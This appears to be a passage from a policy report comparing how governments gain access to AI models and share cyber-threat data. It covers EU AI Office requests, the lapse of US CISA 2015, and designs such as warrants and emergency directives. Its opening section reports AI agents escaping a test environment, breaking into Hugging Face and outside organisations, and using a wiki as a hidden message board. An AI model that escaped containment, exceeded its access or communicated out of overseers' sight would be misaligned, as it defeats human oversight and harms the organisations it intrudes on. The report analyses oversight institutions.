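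OpenAI and Anthropic provide a clearer case because the AI Office sought information from both companies about the same incidents, first on a voluntary basis and then using its legal power. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had left its test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September the Commission described its contact with both companies as close but would not say whether either had received a formal request. Both companies gave the office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report of 14 October.

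The questions continued into November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the Commission had asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It has not published the replies, so outsiders cannot tell whether legal pressure led the companies to disclose facts they had held back.

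Whether the power covers these incidents is also disputed. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the Act applies to a model that escapes from a test. The difficulty probably comes from an exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The doubt has not stopped the office from asking questions so far, but if a developer challenged the Commission on this point, the office could have to wait for a court ruling even with the power, staff and questions ready.

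Mandatory incident reporting has had a similarly unclear start. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay. On 5 September OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission said that the company had filed a report. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. Regnier declined to say when the report arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether officials learned of the incident any sooner under the legal duty than they would have through voluntary reports, which Britain's institute relies on.

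Staffing limits what the office can do with its powers. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament the office had more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The Next Web puts the team that began enforcement at 36, though that figure may cover a different group. AISI has more than 100 technical staff but no power to compel anyone. LaCasse relayed an April report that officials inside the AI Office thought it had too few people and too little authority within the EU hierarchy to handle a major crisis, a complaint that the August powers only partly addressed.

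This may be one reason why the office has sent questions rather than demanded access to models. A few specialists can send the same questions to dozens of companies, but each evaluation of a frontier model needs secure computers, test material and weeks of expert work. Techzine reports that the Commission's own research centre is helping to build a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. Until it is ready, the office could make only limited use of its right to require access under Article 92, unless the Commission sent outside experts to test the model.

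In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil-society groups urged EU leaders in November to have the Commission follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The groups pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and they wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations. The letter suggests that, almost four months after these powers began, the Commission had only asked for information.

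Comparing one office before and after one date cannot isolate the effect of the law. The Hugging Face break-in became public in July, just before the powers took effect in August. The office would surely have asked OpenAI about it with or without them, and OpenAI had a strong reason to look helpful whatever the law required. Developers also knew the date a year in advance, and some may have prepared documents or started cooperating more before then. That would make the powers look less effective than they were, because part of their effect would be counted in the "before" period.

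### The lapse of the American sharing law

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes legal risks that might stop companies from telling the government or each other about attacks, rather than compelling them to share. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, a law firm's account, lists an exemption from competition law, confidential treatment of commercial information shared with the government, and protection for communications between lawyers and clients. The Act also limits companies' liability for sharing.

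The Act expired under its ten-year sunset clause at the end of 30 September 2025 and was out of force for six weeks, until 12 November. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, recalled that experts had warned information sharing would cease. The government's automated exchange for threat data stayed online, according to Bloomberg's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025), so companies could still send data if they accepted the risk.

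Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) found that sharing continued during the lapse, but that companies had to reassess their legal exposure. Some could rely on private arrangements. Bloomberg's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation* reported before the expiry that the information technology industry's sharing centre offered its members non-disclosure agreements and a promise of anonymity. Such arrangements replace only part of what the statute provided, because a contract can stop members from revealing one another's secrets but cannot grant an exemption from competition law or public-records requests.

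In the CyberScoop opinion article *CISA’s expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration*, Michael Centrella, head of public policy at the security company SecurityScorecard, reports that the volume of threat data passing through formal channels fell by more than 70% during the lapse. He attributes the figure to preliminary data from industry groups and federal partners, but does not name them or give the period of comparison. The article also reports delays of 24 to 48 hours in alerts that had once gone out automatically, and a 12% rise in ransomware activity detected in healthcare. Such a rise within weeks could have many causes, and ransomware was already common in hospitals while the Act was in force.

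Even if the 70% figure is accurate, it may be weak evidence about the law. The DHS Office of Inspector General's audit *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), published four days before the Act expired, counted the threat indicators and defensive measures shared each year through the automated exchange. An indicator is a technical clue, such as the address of a server attackers use.

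| Year | Items shared | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | – |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | +154% |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | +4% |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | +163% |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | −18% |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | −92% |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | +30% |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | +877% |

The Act was in force throughout these years. The 92% fall in 2022 happened because one federal body that had shared about nine million items stopped taking part. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one company, which joined that March and supplied 83% of the items in the collection for federal agencies and 89% of those in the public collection. If that company alone had paused in October 2025, for legal or other reasons, the total could easily have fallen by more than 70%.

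The number of participants is a steadier measure. It fell by 65%, from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024, while the legal protection stayed the same, so that protection was evidently not enough to keep organisations in the exchange. The inspector general blamed inadequate recruitment by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which runs the exchange.

The government shutdown makes the lapse harder still to interpret. It began on 1 October 2025, the day the protections disappeared, and the bill that ended it on 12 November also revived the Act. Many federal employees were off work during the shutdown, so companies had fewer people to send data to and received fewer alerts in return. Federal support for the main sharing centre for state and local governments also ended on 30 September, and the centre moved to paid membership, according to Particle News' *Cyber information sharing law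 expires as federal backing for MS-ISAC ends*. A drop in sharing that autumn could therefore reflect a lack of legal cover, staff or money.

Researchers could better separate these causes by looking at data that companies share only with one another. The lapse removed legal protection from this sharing too, but the shutdown should have had little direct effect on it. If sharing between companies held steady while sharing with the government fell, the shutdown would be the more likely cause. If both fell by a similar amount, the lapse in legal protection was probably the larger cause. No figures from the lapse separate the two kinds of sharing, and the reported 70% fall combines industry and federal sources.

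The best available testimony suggests that the law's expiry had a small effect on sharing between companies. It comes from Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), published a year after the expiry, Daniel said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, or from sharing more. He also noticed fewer alerts from the federal cyber agency, which he attributed to reduced staff and funding. Members of an established alliance are the companies most likely to keep sharing regardless, so his account is weak evidence about firms that were still deciding whether to join.

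Congress has since extended the Act for short periods. The November bill ran to 30 January 2026, and the protections then lapsed until 3 February, too briefly to measure any effect. The next extension lasted to the end of September. Wiley Connect reads that extension as retroactive to the original expiry in 2025, but the agency's guidance lists both lapses as gaps in protection, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Either way, companies deciding what to share in October 2025 could not have counted on retroactive protection. In September 2026, a stopgap funding bill moved the expiry to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

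In early December the Act was therefore days from a third lapse, although few politicians oppose what it does. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if it includes a provision to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, describes a letter in which 35 industry groups argued that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a weakness and an attack, and that defenders need legal certainty to act quickly. The groups would benefit from protection from lawsuits, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. Because Congress has tied each extension to a funding bill, another lapse would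 probably coincide with another shutdown and be just as hard to study.

Renewal would not settle how the Act applies to AI. A November report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, relayed experts' concern that uncertainty about liability makes companies reluctant to share information about AI tools. According to Bureaucracy Times, the report also found that AI-specific threats are hard to report under a law written before generative AI. Daniel thought the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed, but wanted Congress to add threats such as distillation. A company that discovers such an attack today may still need a lawyer's opinion on whether the Act's protection applies, even if it has a working channel for sharing the information and a recipient willing to take it.

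The United States has also tried to make some of this reporting compulsory. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents once the federal cyber agency has issued rules. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline, and the rules have been under review at the White House since 1 October 2026. More than four years after the law passed, the government still depends on companies to report voluntarily.

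### What consent and compulsion each achieved

Voluntary cooperation produced the fastest access to models in this evidence. AISI tested Mythos Preview in the month it was announced, and OpenAI offered the Commission a model before any law required it, though in both cases the company wanted to cooperate. A legal power is unlikely to provide faster access, since a formal demand takes time to draft and a developer may contest it.

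The EU's struggle to obtain Mythos comes closest to a refusal. If the Act had covered a model kept off the general market and the Commission had been able to require access from April, the Commission might have saved up to about four months before August. That is an upper limit because the AI Office would still have needed people and a secure place to run the tests, and ENISA would still have had to negotiate its defensive use of the model. The 39 days after the power to require access began show that having it did not settle the matter at once.

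The power to compel is more clearly an advantage in obtaining information. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents did not satisfy the AI Office, it could demand answers, backed by penalties, whereas AISI could only have asked again. The advantage is still partly unproven, because outsiders don't know how good the answers were.

The American lapse suggests that a missing law may deter new relationships more than it disrupts existing ones. Companies that had shared data for years had contracts, habits and colleagues they trusted, and they seem largely to have continued. Newcomers faced the risk without any of these. The same may be true of model testing. Anthropic and AISI already had a working relationship when Mythos arrived, whereas ENISA had to negotiate its terms from scratch. Statistics on volume would miss most of this effect because they exclude companies that decided against starting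 to share.

A company may also cooperate because it expects to be compelled later. A legal power could then secure cooperation without being used or leaving a record of its effect, and critics could cite years of voluntary agreements as proof that it was unnecessary. This could explain Anthropic's offer to ENISA, which came two months before the Commission's powers began. It is an unlikely explanation for AISI's access in April, because Britain was not about to introduce such a power.

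## Institutional designs compared for speed and accountability

A government can authorise a public body to do new AI security work in several ways. It can set up the body by executive decision, exempt named testers from a criminal law, or pass a statute and leave the details to ministers. For more intrusive work, it can require officials to get independent approval first, supervise them while they act under a temporary law, or let them give urgent orders that are reviewed later. The choice affects how soon work begins, who can stop it, and what tends to go wrong.

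### Bodies created by executive decision

France set up its national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, without a vote in parliament. A government white paper recommended such an agency in June 2008, and a decree of 7 July 2009 created it inside the prime minister's defence secretariat. The constitution allowed this because Article 34 lists the subjects reserved for parliament and Article 37 leaves the rest to the government, including most decisions about how to organise its own departments. ANSSI took over an existing directorate, so it had staff from the start.

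The decree could not give ANSSI authority over private companies. In December 2013 parliament passed a law that let the prime minister impose cybersecurity rules on operators of vital services. The government then had to write the rules, and the first ones for individual sectors took effect in July 2016. ANSSI could give advice almost immediately, but it had existed for seven years before any operator had to follow these rules.

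The French government used a similar method for AI. The National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) opened on 31 January 2025 (LNE, 2025). It brings together four existing bodies, including ANSSI and LNE, the national measurement laboratory, and is not a separate legal entity. The defence secretariat and the government's directorate for enterprise lead it jointly, according to InDiplomacy. Its members keep their existing powers.

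Data-protection rules can still delay the work of a body created by decree. According to the record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, a decree of 13 July 2021 created Viginum, a unit in the same secretariat that looks for foreign manipulation of online debate. Viginum needed another decree before it could collect personal data from online platforms, which the government issued in December, almost five months later.

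Germany took much longer than France to begin, although no law prevented it from acting sooner. Both countries endorsed a statement in Seoul in May 2024 supporting the creation of AI institutes, and France opened INESIA eight months later. Germany's National Security Council, a cabinet committee chaired by the chancellor, did not decide to found an institute until 8 June 2026, more than two years after Seoul, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) also reported the decision and noted that the BSI, the federal cybersecurity office, had done such work until then.

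The institute started quickly after the council's decision. A core team from the BSI and the Federal Network Agency was at work by early August, and the government formally announced the opening on 31 August, 12 weeks after the decision. According to why.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), the BSI examines the cybersecurity of leading models and the network agency covers safety more broadly.

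The council's decision gave neither agency new powers, and both work within the tasks their statutes already assign them. Under Article 87 of the German constitution, a new independent federal authority needs a federal statute, so placing the institute inside two existing authorities avoided having to wait for a bill.

That shortcut may make it harder to obtain models. The government describes the institute as non-regulatory, but the network agency coordinates enforcement of the AI Act in Germany. Pralle and colleagues point out that a developer might fear that the agency would use information shared with the institute to ask the European Commission to take action. They suggest the institute should perhaps give the two agencies only general findings that do not identify a developer. This would be awkward while the agencies' own staff do the institute's testing.

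The lack of a statute also affects recruitment. German budget rules generally prevent federally funded bodies from paying staff more than comparable federal employees. Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026) calls for a statute that would exempt the institute from this rule and eventually make access to classified material possible. Pralle and colleagues suggest a company owned by the federal government, like SPRIND, Germany's agency for disruptive innovation. A 2023 law lets SPRIND approve higher pay itself when there are compelling reasons, and carry 30% of its annual federal funding over into later years. SPRIND had operated for about four years before it received these freedoms, so a federally owned AI company could also start work first and receive them later.

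In July 2026 the German government could not yet say what permanent legal form its AI security institute would take. After the institute opened, Wählisch (2026) observed in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that many questions that will determine what it can accomplish were still unsettled.

The government that creates such a body can also close it, merge it or change its purpose, and the body has no expiry date to force a public review. France may soon reorganise its arrangements. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, told deputies that the prime minister had decided to create a national authority for digital matters and AI, according to another record from the Assemblée nationale.

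### Permission for named testers

Some safety tests require an exemption from criminal law. In Britain it is a crime to make or possess child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, so a developer that tests whether its model will produce such an image could commit an offence if the model does. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such images online and has them removed, describes this obstacle in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the law blocked companies from testing or exposed them to significant legal risk.

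The Internet Watch Foundation's *King's Speech Debate Briefing* (2023) urged MPs to raise the lack of oversight of technologies before their release, but did not ask for an exemption for testers. The Crime and Policing Bill already contained a narrow power to authorise tests. On 12 November 2025, the government proposed a wider power that also covered extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and AI systems that give advice on grooming children. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the minister presenting the change to the Lords 15 days later.

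The bill became law on 29 April 2026, 168 days after the government proposed the wider power, but this did not make the tests legal straight away. According to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the Act lets a minister permit suitable organisations to hold image generators for purposes such as testing. The minister still has to write regulations, get both Houses of Parliament to approve them and then authorise each tester. By early December 2026, almost 13 months after the proposal, no authorised test was publicly known.

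Some of that time went on necessary questions. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the UK Government promised a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing. Ministers must also consult the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's justice department on parts of the regulations. The testing defence was among the changes that triggered a separate consent process in the Scottish Parliament.

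It is also unclear when the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* takes effect. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a law firm's guide, gave the date as 29 June 2026. But in late August, the Act's official text still marked the new offence of making or possessing an AI tool designed to create abuse images as not in force.

The statute itself provides defences to that offence for Ofcom (the communications regulator) and the three main intelligence agencies, but not for AISI. Ministers can authorise testers inside government departments, so AISI could receive permission in the same way as a company or charity.

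The Internet Watch Foundation acted on 199 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2024 and 426 in the same months of 2025, although the number of individual images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560. Its *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) reported more images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. These figures suggest that delay causes harm, but they do not show how much, because offenders can use older open models that new tests will not change. The permission to test does not oblige any developer to do so. Some campaigners wanted the government to do more, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

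### Powers that parliament cannot yet see

The testers are waiting because Parliament passed a framework statute, which sets a principle and lets ministers fill in the rules through delegated legislation. The British clause on AI agents works the same way. This design lets a government legislate before it has worked out the details, but members of parliament vote on powers whose final form they cannot know.

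In the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, the Home Office asked for authority to create new criminal offences for testers who break their conditions, in case the "fully developed testing regime" needed them. Ministers can also change the list of offences from which testers are exempt. Parliament has no vote on who receives an authorisation or on the conditions attached to it.

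The department argued that testing conditions are technical and will have to change as AI does, and that ministers must be able to authorise new testers promptly to avoid a gap in testing. Both arguments are reasonable. Members of Parliament could also see the most important limit, that the exemption covers only tests of whether a technology can produce prohibited material.

Even so, a later vote gives Parliament limited control. Members can normally accept or reject regulations but not amend them, and the House of Commons last rejected a set in 1979. A House of Lords committee complained in *Democracy Denied?* (2021) that governments rely too much on "skeleton" bills, which leave most of the policy to ministers. This objection applies more strongly to the clause on AI agents, whose limits ministers have not yet written, than to the testing power.

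A framework statute can also stay unused for a long time. France issued its first sector rules about 30 months after its 2013 law. Governments could shorten this wait by publishing draft regulations while the bill is still in parliament. Members would then know more about what they were approving, and officials would have a text ready when the bill became law.

### Approval before officials act

In Britain, the police and intelligence agencies need a warrant to intercept communications or hack into a device. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, most of these warrants take effect only after approval by a judicial commissioner, who must hold or have held high judicial office. A minister or senior police officer first decides that the action is necessary and proportionate, and the commissioner reviews that decision. If the commissioner refuses, the applicant can ask the Investigatory Powers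 Commissioner, who heads the commissioners, to reconsider.

In urgent cases, the warrant can take effect immediately, but a commissioner must review it within three working days. If the commissioner refuses to approve it, officials must stop as soon as they can, and the commissioner can order them to destroy what they collected. An ordinary warrant lasts six months unless renewed. Japan's 2025 statute also combines prior approval by an independent commission with an exception for emergencies.

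Parliament could therefore require approval in advance without making officials wait during an attack. Setting up the system took more than two years. An official review recommended judicial approval in June 2015, the Act passed in November 2016, and the commissioners began approving warrants in stages in 2018.

The commissioners' annual reports record very few refusals among thousands of decisions. Refusal rates alone do not show whether the judges are too accommodating or whether officials, knowing that a judge will read their applications, prepare them carefully and withdraw or improve weak ones after questions.

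A more serious weakness is that commissioners depend on what applicants tell them. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, found that MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had unlawfully kept some data for years because it lacked proper arrangements for review and deletion. Officials had obtained warrants without disclosing these failings, so neither ministers nor commissioners could take them into account. An authoriser for AI inspections could be misled in the same way if officials overstated how securely they could store a developer's model.

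### Supervision during an operation

A 2017 Dutch act required an independent board, the TIB, to approve much of the intelligence services' hacking in advance, but the Netherlands later decided that this was too slow for some cyber operations. In January 2021, an evaluation committee concluded that a single check at the start did not suit operations that change from day to day. Attackers move between servers, and the services could lose sight of them while preparing a new application. In April 2021, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that the act had put pressure on the services' effectiveness, and that legislators had paid too little attention beforehand to how it would work in practice.

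A temporary act changed the arrangement from 1 July 2024. When the services investigate countries with offensive cyber programmes against Dutch interests, they can follow an attacker to another server under an existing approval, and they no longer need the TIB to assess all the technical risks in advance. In return, a separate supervisor, the CTIVD, watches operations as they happen and can order the services to stop and delete data. The services' ministers can appeal to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

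Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan. He objected to removing an independent technical check from the stage when it could still prevent a dangerous hack. Supervision during an operation can correct a mistake only after the services have begun, and perhaps after they have damaged an uninvolved company's computer. But the CTIVD sees how an operation develops, which a board that reads an application cannot.

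The change was meant to increase speed but was itself slow, taking effect about 41 months after the evaluation committee reported. The act expires after four years, in mid-2028, so the government will have to persuade parliament again to keep the new system. A useful review would compare the days the services saved with the number of operations the CTIVD had to halt.

An expiry date also carries a risk. If parliament is late with a replacement, the services may have to return to a system that two official reviews criticised.

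### Orders first, review afterwards

The fastest design in practice is the emergency directive. In 2015, Congress gave the US homeland security secretary the power to order civilian federal agencies to take any lawful action on their computer systems in response to a serious threat. The secretary acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). On 13 December 2020, as news broke that spies had hidden malicious code in network software made by SolarWinds, CISA told these agencies to disconnect the affected products by noon the next day.

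The power covers only the civilian government. When Microsoft disclosed attacks on its Exchange email software on 2 March 2021, the agency issued a directive the next day, but it could only advise private companies. More than a month later, the FBI obtained a court warrant to remove the attackers' hidden access from hundreds of computers, many belonging to companies that had not removed it themselves. The comparison shows how much speed depends on who owns the system, though it is imperfect because the FBI entered other people's machines, while the directive told agencies to fix their own.

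No judge or independent body has to approve a directive. The secretary must notify the White House budget office and the affected agencies immediately, state the reasons, use the least intrusive means possible, and report to Congress once a year. These checks are light, but directives bind only other parts of the government, and an agency can usually reconnect a system later.

A quick order can still leave systems unrepaired. In September 2025 the agency gave federal bodies about a day to deal with flaws in Cisco security devices. In November it found that some devices those bodies had reported as patched were still running vulnerable software. Directives can also outlast the emergency. Under the law, they should last for the shortest practicable period, yet in January 2026 the agency closed ten at once, the earliest from January 2019.

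Later review is also easy to neglect. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office examined a related practice, US agencies issuing rules without first asking for public comments. In its sample, agencies invited comments afterwards on 77 major rules but never responded to those they received on 26 of them. An emergency power needs a consequence if the review doesn't happen. Under Germany's new active-defence law, urgent orders lapse unless a court confirms them. The Commerce Department's order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models had no such limit.

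### Speed and control side by side

The table uses one leading example of each design. The times start from different events, so they show where each design is slow but cannot be used to rank the six.

| Design | Time to first action | Powers | Who can stop it | Expiry | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive decision (German AI institute) | About 8 weeks from decision to a working team | Those its host agencies already have | The government | None, but closure is easy | Loses access, staff or independence |
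| Framework statute (French rules for vital operators) | About 30 months from law to first rules | Binding duties on companies | Parliament or the courts | None | Rules arrive late or go further than members expected |
| Temporary statute (Dutch cyber operations) | About 41 months from evaluation to new powers | Hacking and data collection | The supervisor, during the operation | Mid-2028 | Damage occurs before the supervisor acts, or renewal is late |
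| Urgent order (US emergency directives) | About a day from disclosure to order | Orders to civilian federal agencies | The secretary or the White House | When officials close it | Agencies report repairs they have not made |
| Prior approval (UK judicial commissioners) | Immediate if urgent, with review in three working days | Interception and hacking | A judicial commissioner | Six months for an ordinary warrant | The judge receives incomplete information |
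| Named testers (UK abuse-image tests) | 168 days from proposal to Act, no known first test | Exemption from specified offences | The minister who authorised the tester | Depends on the authorisation | Testers wait for regulations |

Emergency directives and urgent warrants are fast because legislatures did the slow work of authorizing them years earlier. Congress had passed the law behind the SolarWinds directive five years before the attack, so issuing the directive required no wait for new legal authority. Governments can shorten future delays in the same way by creating tightly limited powers before they need them.

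### Whether procedure disables the state

Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) that American lawyers overestimate how far rules on consultation, explanation and court review make agencies legitimate and protect them from capture by industry. In his view, well-funded companies can use each extra step to delay or weaken a regulation, while ordinary people rarely take part. The public also judges a government by whether it is competent, prompt and fair, so an agency that follows every step and achieves nothing may lose legitimacy.

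This matters especially for AI security bodies, because a developer with many lawyers can contest each request for a model, and the model may be out of date before the dispute ends. In an earlier article, *Remedial Restraint in Administrative Law* (2017), Bagley argued that courts should not automatically cancel an agency's action because of a legal mistake. The German Constitutional Court did something similar when it let Hesse's police keep using their analysis platform under temporary limits.

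Other scholars think that procedure gives power much of its authority. Jerry Mashaw, in *Reasoned Administration and Democratic Legitimacy* (2018), defended the duty to give reasons as a way for unelected officials to justify their decisions to citizens. Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which draws on interviews with Chicago residents, found that people who thought the police and courts used fair procedures were more likely to see them as legitimate, and that people who saw them as legitimate were more likely to obey the law. This finding may not hold for an AI company weighing a fine against a product launch, but it may apply to the researchers and engineers whose informal help an institute needs.

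The evidence that procedure slows government is also mixed. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) found little sign that growing procedural demands had seriously reduced the number of US federal rules, or the speed at which agencies issued them, between 1950 and 1990. But part of Bagley's complaint is that officials never attempt some rules because the process looks too hard, and the study could not count those.

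The two sides disagree less about AI security than it first appears. Bagley mainly criticises the steps an agency must take when it uses a power, not the requirement that a legislature grant the power. The reforms in *The Procedure Fetish* would not have made Germany found its institute sooner, since the government needed no consultation or vote and still waited two years. The argument is stronger against the many steps that British testers face after Parliament has accepted the principle. Even there, a careful check on who may create and store such images is easy to justify, but ministers could have prepared much of it while the bill was in Parliament.

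Procedure seems to help a power survive. The short-lived US reporting duty for AI developers rested on an executive order, which was easier to remove than a statute would have been. But a statute with weak safeguards can also fail, as the Dutch law on fraud detection did.

The timing of a check should therefore depend on how easily the action can be undone. If officials wrongly disconnect a government server, they can switch it back on the next day, so later review is usually enough. They cannot undo the theft of a model they stored carelessly, or forget private messages they have read, so storing models and reading messages should require an independent check beforehand, except in real emergencies. Ordering a company to withdraw a model lies between the two. The company can relaunch it, but may never recover lost customers, so an urgent order should lapse within days unless an independent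 body confirms it.

The table applies this reasoning to AI security work for a country that protects privacy and property roughly as European countries do.

| Function | Suitable design | Most important condition |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing research and testing by agreement | Body created by executive decision | Separation from regulators, with a statute later for pay and the right to publish |
| Tests that could themselves be a crime | Permission for named testers | Draft regulations ready before the Act passes |
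| Scanning exposed systems and receiving attack data | Framework statute | Limits on data and its use in the Act, technical methods in the regulations |
| Ordering government systems offline | Urgent order with later review | Independent checks that agencies made the repairs |
| Entering a private computer to stop an attack | Prior approval, with an urgent exception | Automatic lapse if no judge confirms the order |
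| Following an attacker across many servers | Temporary statute with supervision during the operation | A supervisor that can order an immediate halt |
| Requiring access to an unreleased model | Framework statute with prior approval for contested demands | Secure storage that an outsider has inspected |
| Withdrawing a dangerous model | Specific statute allowing an urgent order | Written technical reasons and confirmation within days |
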